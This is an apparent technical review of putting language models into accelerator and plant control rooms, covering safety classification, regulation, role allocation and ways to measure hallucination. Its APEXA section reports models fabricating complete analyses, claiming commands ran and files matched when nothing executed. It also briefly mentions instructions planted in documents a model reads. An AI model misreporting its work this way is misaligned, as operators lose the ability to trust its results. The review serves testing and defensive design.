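A language model cannot be in Class I, because nobody can write a full specification for it or trace its behaviour through its weights. It belongs in Class II or Class III, depending on whether anyone can state the properties it needs and show that it has them.

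*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) requires an assessor to know which queries the rest of the system will put to a model, and to have an argument that the model answers those queries accurately. The paper excludes language models, but the requirement applies equally to them. A general-purpose assistant does not meet the first condition, because operators can ask it anything, so it belongs in Class III.

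Better models alone do not change this, because the class depends on what engineers can demonstrate about a defined job, and a model can improve without anyone defining its job. Narrowing the job does help. For example, a model with fixed weights that sorts alarm messages into 20 known categories has a finite set of outputs, and testers can count its errors on real messages. Engineers could make a fair case for Class II there, but a small conventional classifier might do the same work and leave them much less to demonstrate.

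If a general-purpose model is Class III, the scheme leaves it only level D, and many control-room assistants do not start there. TR 5469's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, meaning how often a protective system has to act. An agent that changes magnet currents can do exactly that. Roughly,

harmful events per year ≈ demands per year × probability that the interlock fails on demand

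If an interlock fails on one demand in 1,000 and has to act once a year, it will fail to prevent harm about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's bad settings increase the demands to one a month, it will fail about once in 83 years, even though its failure rate per demand is unchanged.

A designer can move such an agent from level C towards level D by putting a tool layer of ordinary software between the model and the machine. The tool layer rejects any setting outside a fixed range and limits how often settings may change. The laboratory's safety analysis then assumes the worst sequence of commands that the tool layer would let through, so no output from the model can raise the demand rate above what the analysis allows. The safety argument now depends on the tool layer, which engineers can develop and review as Class I.

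A model with no write access can also reach level C through the operator's actions. Suppose an interlock trips and the model wrongly attributes the trip to a faulty sensor. If the operator accepts this diagnosis and bypasses the interlock, the model has affected a safety function without writing to any PV. Network separation does not prevent this, so keeping a read-only assistant at level D requires a rule that nobody may bypass an interlock on the model's diagnosis alone.

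### Objections to the scheme

Two German specialists in occupational safety, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, criticised the scheme while it was still a draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they object that the usage levels do not account for the actual risk from the whole system and its application. They also find the technology classes unsatisfactory, because these depend on compliance with functional safety standards, and the report was written because those standards do not cover AI. Nor do the classes take account of a technology's particular features.

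A note to the published table contains a reply to the risk objection. Designers set the requirements for each usage level by applying the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, which begin by analysing how likely and how severe the harm is. On this reading, TR 5469 supplements IEC 61508, and risk is taken into account through the safety integrity level. The published text also links the classification to a later chapter that Steimers and Bömer thought more useful, which covers properties such as automation, transparency and the complexity of the environment.

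The reply works for Class II but does little for Class III, where every application gets the same verdict in the table. An agent that might trip an interlock on a laboratory pump and one that might trip an interlock on a 362 MJ beam are both rated level C, Class III, with no accepted method, though a sensible engineer would treat them differently. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends precaution where severe consequences combine with uncertainty. The scheme therefore works best as a second step, after a designer has considered consequences and barriers, for finding out what evidence a proposed role would need.

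Ladkin instead objects that TR 5469's description of AI doesn't fit an adaptive flight controller. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. In an adaptive flight controller, the learned part itself issues commands to the actuators. An agent that writes setpoints is closer to this controller than to a source of predictions, which is another reason to have conventional software decide which commands go through.

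TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations may still take such documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists its scope as AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use the new specification alongside the existing functional safety standards.

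The work is slow. The project entry for Part 1 (the requirements) in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* dates from May 2024. Part 3 (the worked examples) was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A draft can still change substantially after that stage, so a design team should not yet promise compliance with it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Security agencies have been stricter about language models than standards bodies have. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure,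 such as water and power systems.

It describes a plant with the Purdue model, a common way to divide industrial networks into layers. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems and operator displays at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive machine learning is typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

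The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible data. They conclude that language models and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". In this document, "safety" always means functional safety, so the agencies are advising against letting a model decide whether to trip a machine, but not against using one to help an operator tune it.

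Accelerator laboratories have put language models well below the business levels of the Purdue model. The ALS assistant and the APS agents read and write live process variables, which corresponds roughly to levels 1 and 2. In May 2026, at the ALS beamline testing Lightfall, the agent launched an autonomous scan that moved two real detector axes in response to one typed request.

These deployments do not conflict with the sentence about safety decisions. Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its tools are not part of the equipment or personnel safety envelope. Device controllers and independent hardware reject unsafe commands whether they come from a model or a person. The deployments also do not break a rule about network levels, because the agencies only describe typical practice for those levels.

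CISA and its partners prefer architectures that push data out of the plant network, so that the AI has no lasting connection into it. The main conflict with this advice is that an agent that reads live signals and sets magnets needs such a connection. Mayet's GAIA, whose language model ran outside the control network, came closer to the recommended pattern when it performed searches.

The agencies also want plants to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice. An ALS assistant that needs approval for every write formally satisfies this. Lightfall requires confirmation only for motor moves above a set distance. That may be reasonable for a detector stage with hard stops, but it would be hard to defend for a chemical dosing valve. Accelerators can take more of this risk because they have fast, independent protection and because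 the main consequence of most failures is lost beam time. A plant that copies the assistant without equivalent protection lacks a safeguard that the accelerator design relies on.

### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, namely safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity (Annex III). Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, among other duties.

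These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both dates are fixed rather than tied to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not plan on another delay.

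A system in service before the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as such a change, so an operator who expects to upgrade regularly should probably prepare for the full rules.

A research accelerator is not on the Annex III list, and the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A tuning assistant at a European light source is therefore unlikely to be high-risk under the infrastructure heading. At a power station, the classification depends largely on the model's function. A model that could trip a turbine to protect it would almost certainly be a safety component, while a document search is very unlikely to be one.

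The US Department of Energy's Order 420.2D, *Safety of Accelerators*, issued in 2022, applies to most accelerators that the department funds, including the ALS, the APS and Fermilab's machines. Each laboratory must analyse its hazards in a safety assessment document and define an accelerator safety envelope, which sets the limits and essential controls within which the machine may run. It must also have a process for identifying unreviewed safety issues, which are changes or discoveries that the existing analysis may not cover.

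The 2022 order has no special provisions for AI, but a laboratory can still base a test on these requirements. Before connecting a model, it should check whether any command the model could issue would take the machine outside the envelope, weaken an essential control or create an unanalysed hazard. A model that can only search the logbook easily passes this test, while one with write access to a PV that feeds a radiation interlock fails. The order covers the protection of workers, the public and the environment, so a laboratory that also wants to prevent equipment damage, such as melted collimators, has to set its own rules.

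Nuclear regulators have so far said more about autonomy than about particular kinds of AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), which sets direction but does not license anything, outlines four levels of AI use at nuclear plants. At level 1, the AI gives insight that does not affect plant safety or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person vets and carries out. At level 3, it makes decisions and operates under human oversight, and at level 4 it operates without relying on people. The commission expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

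Agents can be hard to classify as level 2 or level 3. An operator who approves one magnet change has vetted a recommendation (level 2), but one who approves a script with several hundred movements and then watches it run is overseeing a machine that operates (level 3). A nuclear plant considering an ALS-style assistant should expect the questions that apply to level 3.

### An allocation for a light source

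The table applies these considerations to a synchrotron light source. It assumes that the interlocks work independently of the control software and that the tool layer enforces limits on every command.

| Function | If the model is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Independent barrier | Permitted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook search | Lost minutes, or an outdated value reused | Yes, once someone notices | The original entry, one click away | Answer freely, with links to entries |
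| Alarm explanation | Operator pursues the wrong fault | Lost beam time is gone | The full alarm list stays on screen | Explain alarms, but never hide or acknowledge them |
| Fault diagnosis | Wrong repair, or a restart with the fault still present | Repair in the worst case | A measurement that could disprove the diagnosis; interlocks stay active | Propose causes and tests; a person decides |
| Script writing | The wrong device moves, perhaps many times | Usually, if the script saved the old settings | Code review, a trial on a simulation, tool-layer limits | Run read-only code in isolation; draft code that writes, for review |
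| Magnet setpoints | All experiments lose beam; overheating at worst | The setting, yes; the lost beam time, no | Tool-layer limits, then machine protection | Request listed channels within limits, after approval |
| Interlock bypass | Damage or injury that the interlock would have prevented | Possibly not | The bypass removes it | No access; may find the procedure and list active bypasses |
| Interlock logic | A hidden defect that appears when someone needs the interlock | Possibly not | Independent verification and a test of the finished interlock | No part in operation; may look for errors in logic that people wrote |

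Using a language model to explain alarms is riskier than using it to search the logbook if the operator stops looking at the alarms themselves. An explanation shown beside the alarm list leaves the operator free to disagree with it. But if the model replaces 40 alarms with a one-sentence summary, the operator can no longer see the individual alarms, and the model is filtering safety information even though it has read-only access.

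Fault diagnosis needs the most judgement. Pandolfi and colleagues, who use Claude Sonnet 4.6, consider agents unreliable at diagnosing faults when conditions are ambiguous. A wrong diagnosis matters mainly when somebody acts on it, so the diagnosis should be tested first. If the model diagnoses a blocked water line, for example, somebody reads the flow meter before restarting the magnet. This allocation doesn't depend on the model being poor at diagnosis, so it still applies to newer, stronger models.

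Permission to change setpoints should vary by channel. A small corrector magnet with a narrow range can have a permissive rule. A bending magnet that affects every beamline needs a stricter one, and insertion-device gaps need a rule between the two. Where a validated tuning routine exists, the model should have permission only to start it, as in the APS emittance scans.

Interlock bypass is the only function in the table that safeguards elsewhere in the design cannot make safe, because it removes the barrier that the other functions rely on. The model should therefore have no credentials for it. Withholding them also helps protect the laboratory against deliberate attacks in which someone plants instructions in a document that the model reads.

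Running interlock logic on a language model would be level A1 with Class III technology, and the model would also be far too slow. Drafting the logic is level B1, for which TR 5469 also has no accepted method. Using the model to search for errors in logic that an engineer has written is safer, because an error it misses leaves the laboratory no worse off than before. This is true only while the laboratory keeps its full programme of verification and testing. If engineers drop a test because the model found no errors, their safety argument relies partly on the model having missed nothing.

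## Measuring hallucination on a facility's own data

The allocation for the light source assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong, whatever the exact rate. A laboratory that wants to relax it, or to choose between two models, needs measured rates. A single "hallucination rate" of 5% is not much help, because it leaves open 5% of what. An assistant that picks the wrong PV once in 20 requests needs a better signal database, while one that invents a calibration once in 20 requests needs a check on whether its commands ran. It makes more sense to count at least five errors separately:

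| Error | Count it per | Where the right answer comes from | How it shows in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong channel | Request for a signal | Experts write down the correct PVs for each request | An invented name fails; a real but wrong one returns a plausible value |
| Unsupported statement | Statement in an answer | A person compares each statement with the retrieved documents | Often not at all, until someone opens the source |
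| Wrong number | Number reported | The archived value for the same PV and time | A report with the wrong value or unit |
| Wrong fault class | Fault, and hour without a fault | Faults injected into a simulation, or repairs that confirmed the cause | Staff inspect the wrong part, or chase a fault that isn't there |
| Fabricated result | Request that needs a computation or command | The tool layer's log of what ran | A complete report with no output file behind it |

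### Wrong channels

The most detailed public test of this error comes from the ALS. *Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction* (Wu, De Chant and colleagues, IPAC accelerator conference, May 2026) tested 27 language models on 101 requests written in operators' jargon. ALS experts supplied the correct PV or PVs for each request. For example, the correct answer to a request for the readback of "the 2nd SHD in sector 4" is `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`.

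Because there were so few pairs, Wu and colleagues used a leave-one-out design. They tested the models on each of the 101 pairs in turn, with the other 100 in the prompt as examples. The models ran at temperature zero, without tools and without writing out their reasoning. An answer counted as an exact match only if the whole set of names was right. For example, a request for the ion pump pressures in sector 11 has six correct PVs, so a model that found only five scored zero on that question.

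In the easiest version, the prompt also listed the fragments of the correct name in alphabetical order: AM00, SHD2, SR04C. The model then only had to arrange them and add the separators. The paper prints naming scores for 13 models, including these:

| Model | Exact match, no hints (%) | Exact match, with fragments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.6 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.6 | 81.2 |
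| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 35.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.7 | 76.2 |

The best scores correspond to 43 and 88 questions out of 101. Without hints, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Flash by one question, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o. The models lacked facts about the ALS, and general ability can't supply a name that can't be inferred from the other 100 examples, so these results are not a ranking of intelligence.

 

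Wu and colleagues have not yet measured how well people do on the same task, and an operator writing PV names from memory might do badly too.

A second task tested the models on how ALS names are put together. They were given 139 fragments and had to identify which ones appear next to each other in real names. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, finding about 60 of the 178 true links and proposing about 150 false ones.

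The paper also scores how closely each predicted name resembles the correct one, character by character. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 out of 1 without hints, although it got fewer than half the names right. This score is a poor guide to safety. If a model writes SR05C instead of SR04C in the example above, 18 of the 19 characters are correct, but the name points to a different sector of the ring.

Neither headline figure shows how often a deployed assistant makes errors. The 87.1% is too high because nobody in a control room supplies fragments of the right answer. The 42.6% comes from a closed-book exam, whereas a deployed assistant can look names up. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* reports that the ALS's PV Finder, which does look names up, averaged 93% with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 104 queries that the developers wrote with 15 accelerator physicists. The same model scored 37.6% in the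 closed-book test. The two tests also differ in ways other than the tools, but the gap is too wide for those differences to be the main reason.

Other facilities got similar results. At the European XFEL, a 3 km X-ray laser near Hamburg, an agent with search tools found 58 of 60 addresses. It ran on GPT-OSS-120b, which a laboratory can host itself. A small free-electron laser in Santa Barbara has only about 300 channels, so its developers put the whole list in the prompt, and the model answered over 90% of 30 queries correctly.

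The state of the facility's data matters a great deal. In a first attempt at the ALS, an agent queried the raw channel database, where 40 years of changes had left inconsistent names and sparse descriptions. It ran many overlapping searches, costing about $1 and taking 10 to 20 seconds per question. PV Finder works better because it searches an older software layer that already organizes the main PVs into a clear hierarchy. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) sort the causes of hallucination into model, data and context. A laboratory that does the same with its own errors may find that cleaning up a database helps more than buying a better model.

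Lookup tools also change which errors remain. PV Finder can return only names that exist, so a laboratory that counts only nonexistent names would give it a perfect score. Its errors are incomplete lists and real PVs that belong to something else. Real but wrong names are the dangerous ones because they produce no error message, and Wu and colleagues warn that they can point monitoring, alarms or control at an unintended signal. Besides nonexistent names, a laboratory should count setpoints confused with readbacks, devices in the wrong sector, and incomplete lists, since each does a different kind of harm.

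Errors also accumulate over a task. If each lookup is right 93% of the time and the errors are independent, every lookup will be right in 86% of tasks with two lookups and 70% of tasks with five.

### Wrong numbers and unsupported statements

Software can check a reported number against the archive if the answer states the PV and the time. It has to check the unit and the quantity as well as the digits. In *Toward Particle Accelerator Machine State Embeddings as a Modality*, Mayet, Hellert and colleagues fed thousands of European XFEL readings into a small language model through an added network. For one machine state, the training text gave a photon energy of 6.0 keV and a pulse intensity of 0.5 mJ. With the added network's influence at the setting used in training, the model repeated both values correctly. When the researchers reduced that influence slightly, the model reported an output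 of 6.0 mJ, which is 12 times too high but would pass a check that looked only for "6.0" in the source.

Even the correct version is weak evidence about the machine, because another language model wrote the training texts. Mayet and colleagues say that finding suitable performance metrics will be the most important part of a follow-up. They suggest using simulated machine states with parameters that the testers can set.

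Unsupported statements take more work to detect, because a person has to split each answer into claims and look for each one in the retrieved documents. For example, "The vacuum leak in sector 7 caused Tuesday's beam loss" makes at least three claims: that there was a leak, that it was in sector 7, and that it caused the loss. The logbook may record the first two but not the third. This check measures support rather than truth, since a logbook entry can be wrong.

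Many developers use a second language model, the "judge", for this work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines how reliably such scores rank chat models. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 test items did better than one judge could with any number of items, because adding items does not average out a judge's bias towards particular models. The benchmarks did not involve control rooms, but the same problem probably arises there, so a laboratory should use at least two judges and have people check a sample of their verdicts.

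### Fabricated results

Tripathi and colleagues, who built the APEXA agent at the APS, saw leading models fabricate whole analyses. When a user asked for a comparison of two detector calibrations, a model would return a table of the geometry, the sizes of the output files, and a claim that the files' checksums were identical. They found that the commands had never run and the files had never existed. One cause was the laboratory's gateway to the models, which could drop a tool call without reporting it. The model then continued as if the call had succeeded.

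APEXA now has a guard in ordinary code. If a response contains tool-call syntax but no tool executed in that turn, the software does not finalise the answer. It inserts a correction and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing executed. Models write tool calls in different formats, so the guard works with a parser that recognises several.

This is a good rule for dropped calls, but it is narrower than the paper's general claim that the guard blocks any result without an executed call behind it. Taken literally, the stated rule would miss several cases:

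- The model describes a result without writing anything that looks like a tool call.
- One tool runs, and the model reports results from two.
- The right tool runs, but the model miscopies its output.
- The tool runs on the wrong file.

APEXA seems to check more than the rule requires. In one case, it could not download a crystal-structure file needed for a fit. None of the tools that had run returned a location for the file, so APEXA flagged the gap and skipped the fit. A laboratory could extend this check to results by requiring every reported number to match a value in the log of a particular call.

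Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often models fabricated results. A laboratory could measure this by sending test requests through a gateway that deliberately drops some calls, then counting the answers that contain a result with no matching log entry.

A computation that actually ran can still be uninformative. Some of APEXA's tasks refine a crystal structure. The software starts from a guess at the spacing of the atoms and adjusts it to fit the X-ray data. If the fit can only find solutions very near its starting point, it may report success and return almost the value it was given. When that value comes from a reference book, the output looks accurate even though the data contributed nothing. Starting the fit from several deliberately wrong values would expose this, because the answers would stay near their starting values instead of converging. Tripathi and colleagues score only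 whether these tasks finish, and say that judging accuracy requires varying the starting structure.

The detector calibrations are better evidence. Two chemically different standards gave detector distances of about 900 mm that agreed to within 0.03 mm. A fit that merely returned its input would be unlikely to produce that agreement. APEXA also rejected two calibrations with physically impossible geometry.

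### Wrong fault classes

Fault diagnosis needs two measures. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the system reports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, a 2025 study from Hitachi) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on a simulated heating and cooling system. The simulation produced ten days of hourly data from nine sensors and included refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. The best model setups detected whether a fault was present with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for a few simple statistical rules.

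Both scores are less impressive than they look. The best setups had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.73. Those figures imply that about 73% of the hours contained a fault and that the model raised the alarm in nearly all hours. The rules did so too. A program that always raised the alarm would also score 0.84 (2 × 0.73 × 1 / 1.73). In a plant where faults are rare, almost all of that program's alarms would be false.

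Naming the fault was harder. GPT-4o's F1 was at most 0.59, and its precision stayed below 0.5, so more than half of the faults it named were absent. The simple rules had an F1 of zero, but their accuracy of 0.71 was higher than GPT-4o's because most fault types are absent most of the time, so accuracy alone is a misleading measure for this task.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models corrections after each round, but most kept reporting faults through a long fault-free period. One setup stopped doing this but then missed the next real fault. The models also gave plausible explanations for wrong answers. One false alarm came with a detailed account of an airflow spike that an expert would have recognised as normal. Newer models may well do better than these old ones, but a laboratory can still use the same method of comparing a model with simple rules and with an alarm that is always on.

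Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, used conventional neural networks to diagnose faults and a language model only to choose which network to run and explain the result. The test used 100 samples from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, half of them easy to diagnose and half uncertain. The language model was to report a fault if the first network gave it a probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise, it was to consult a group of networks and mention the alternatives.

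No language model scored above about 0.83 for accuracy, even when it followed this rule perfectly, because the networks were sometimes wrong. The score also gives half a mark when the true fault appears only among the alternatives. A score of 0.83 over 100 cases could therefore mean 83 correct first diagnoses, or as few as 66 with 34 half marks. In one example, the model named fault 15 at about 30% and fault 21 at about 29%, and earned half a mark for accuracy and full marks for the quality of its report. An operator might find that report useful, but a laboratory should publish the share of correct first diagnoses separately.

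Liang and Sin note that many chemical plants keep their control networks off the internet, so they need a local model. In their test, open models were generally less accurate and worse at following the tool rule. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes a similar move from online to offline models across three industrial projects. It aims to show how established safeguards fit into the architecture of an industrial system. That helps a designer choose safeguards, but each plant still has to count errors before and after adding the safeguards, and again after moving to a local model.

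### Right once or right every time

All these scores treat each question as a single event, but operators ask similar questions every day in different words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

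The prompts are not a fair sample of control-room questions, since the developers kept only seed prompts that at least one model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for assistants that read plots or screenshots. A laboratory can still easily adapt the method by writing each channel request in four ways, running each version several times, and reporting how many requests the assistant gets right in every version and on every run.

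Such a test also separates consistent errors from random ones. Suppose two assistants both score 97% on single tries. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, so repetition leaves its score at 97%. The other fails at random, so it gets four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. The second scores lower, but its errors are easier to catch because its answers to the same question vary between tries.

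### Signals of uncertainty

The simplest way to use disagreement is to ask the same question K times and see how many answers agree:

agreement = size of the largest group of matching answers / K

Semantic entropy uses all the groups. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

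H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Dividing H by log K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose ten tries at a channel request give one PV seven times, another twice and a third once. The agreement is 0.7 and the normalised entropy is about 0.35. If all ten tries match, the entropy is zero. PV names suit this method because software can group them by exact comparison.

A wrong answer can have zero entropy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations, in which the answer changes from one try to the next. A model that reports the setpoint as the readback every time will have zero entropy. Sampling also requires a temperature above zero, because otherwise nearly all the samples will match, and K samples take about K times as much compute as one.

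Recent tests of hallucination detectors are encouraging but uneven. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy measures significantly improved detection across several datasets and models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including one on tool calls. Detector performance depended on both the task and the model. Detectors that could read a model's internal signals had the potential to perform better than the others, but did not do so reliably. The confidence that models stated in words varied especially strongly between settings, so it should not be used to decide whether to move a magnet.

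A laboratory can turn any of these signals into an abstention rule, where the assistant answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered, so the results should include both rates. In an invented example, an assistant gets 7 of 100 channel requests wrong. A threshold makes it decline 15 requests, including 4 of those 7. It then answers 85 requests with 3 errors, or 3.5%, and an operator looks up the other 15 by hand.

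The right threshold depends on the costs. Answering is worthwhile when

P(wrong) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of abstaining

If a manual lookup takes 5 minutes and a wrong PV typically wastes 100 minutes, the assistant should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. This threshold works only if answers with an estimated 5% risk are wrong about 5% of the time, which the laboratory must first check on its own questions.

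### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. The laboratory takes n questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score s, which is high when the model found that answer unlikely. For PV names, s could be 1 minus the share of samples that gave the correct name. To miss the right answer at most a fraction α of the time, the software sorts the scores and sets

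q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, it returns every candidate whose score is at most q. With 101 questions and α = 0.1, q is the 92nd smallest score. The operator might see one PV for an easy request and four for an ambiguous one, and over many requests the list contains the right PV at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee is an average over all requests. If five sixths of requests are routine, the lists could contain the right PV for 98% of routine requests and only 50% of rare ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of question without assumptions about the data.

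The guarantee also requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. This assumption fails when engineers rename signals or when a fault prompts questions that nobody asks in normal operation. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly remedies this by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this method came closer to the promised coverage than the standard method when the subject changed.

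Reweighting questions does not help if the model's behaviour changes while the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested 8 models in 12 configurations that differed in temperature and in quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Calibrating in one configuration and running in another broke the coverage guarantee, even with the same trained model and the same kind of questions. Tests that used matching configurations could substantially overstate the coverage in use, and the size of the error varied between models and datasets. A laboratory that calibrates a full-size model and then installs a compressed copy on a control-room computer therefore has to calibrate again with the copy.

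Social pressure on the model can break the guarantee too, according to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. In a control room, that pressure could come from an operator typing "I'm fairly sure it's the pump" before asking for a diagnosis. Some calibration questions should include such a guess, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

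## Checking a diagnosis for logical consistency

Sampling and calibration treat each answer as a single unit that is either right or wrong. A diagnosis has more structure than a PV name, because it includes what failed, what that failure caused and which readings support the claim. Software can compare these parts with one another and with known facts about the plant. This is useful in a control room during a fault, when nobody knows the right answer yet.

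### What each check can detect

The check that takes the least work looks for contradictions within a diagnosis. It catches a diagnosis that attributes a fault to a failed pump but also lists water flow as normal. It misses any wrong diagnosis that is consistent with itself.

Asking the same question in several wordings catches diagnoses that depend on the phrasing. It also gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. Suppose a laboratory asks 100 fault questions in two wordings each, and 12 pairs of answers name incompatible causes. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 12 of the 200 answers (6%) are wrong. In general,

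error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

There is no matching upper limit because, as with repeated sampling, a consistent error goes unnoticed.

Comparing the diagnosis with the plant's rules and wiring can catch an error that the model repeats however the question is worded. For example, it can rule out a claim that a stuck valve overheated a cavity on a separate water circuit. The check depends on the rules and the wiring map being accurate and complete.

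A diagnosis can pass all of these checks and still be false. Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, use a textbook circuit that shows why. Three multipliers, M1 to M3, should each output 6. Adder A1 sums M1 and M2, and adder A2 sums M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10. Four minimal explanations fit these readings:

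- M1 is faulty and outputs 4.
- A1 is faulty and adds wrongly.
- M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8.
- M2 outputs 4 and A2 adds 2 too many.

Logic alone can't choose among them. An engineer has to measure something else, such as the output of M1.

### How much rewording changes the answers

The best-known industrial test is IBM's *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,667 single-answer questions link faults in ten kinds of machine to the sensors that would reveal them. In one, the model must choose the sensor most relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor (the answer is current). The IBM team then shuffled and relabelled the options, had a language model reword the questions, and counted how often each model answered both the original and the altered version correctly.

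OpenAI's o1 scored 60.4% on the original questions and 44.2% on the altered ones. Each of the ten best models answered both versions of a question correctly less than half the time. The questions are hard for people too, as three experts averaged 60% on a subset. The size of o1's drop is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists it as about 11 percentage points, not 16. Some of the drop came from o1 selecting wrong options along with the right one, under a prompt that didn't specify that only one was correct.

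*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) reports a much larger drop on the same benchmark. After fine-tuning, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 88.0% on 534 test questions but only 40.8% on an altered set with reworded questions. It answered both versions of a question correctly only 39.5% of the time.

I̶t would be a mistake to blame all of this on wording.

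Damarla and Zhu also tested search methods that contain no language model and score each option separately. The best of these fell from 73.4% to 29.2% on the simpler of two altered sets. Reordering and relabelling the options should not affect such a method, so much of the drop probably came from other changes. The paper mentions added distractors and questions with several correct answers.

*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) gives cleaner evidence because it tests rewording and relabelling separately on the IBM questions. Rewording reduced accuracy more than relabelling did. Averaged over the alterations, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 0.19 in accuracy and a Ministral model of the same size lost 0.14. Laboratories that need a local model often consider models of about this size.

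Larger models may be steadier than such tests suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong if they used a synonym. The variation shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers by meaning. A laboratory should therefore check whether two answers identify the same component and the same fault, and ignore differences in phrasing.

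The 2026 results vary widely between models. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy prompts, the best model answered every variant correctly on every try for 92.4% of the prompt families. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The variants change the task slightly, so these gaps include more than the effect of wording.

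A model can also answer paraphrased questions consistently and still contradict itself. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) put survey questions to nine models. Eight gave consistent answers across all paraphrases, while people's answers agreed about 85% of the time. The ninth, Scout, gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing personality items. A control-room test should therefore include opposing questions, such as "Has the klystron failed?" and "Is the klystron healthy?"

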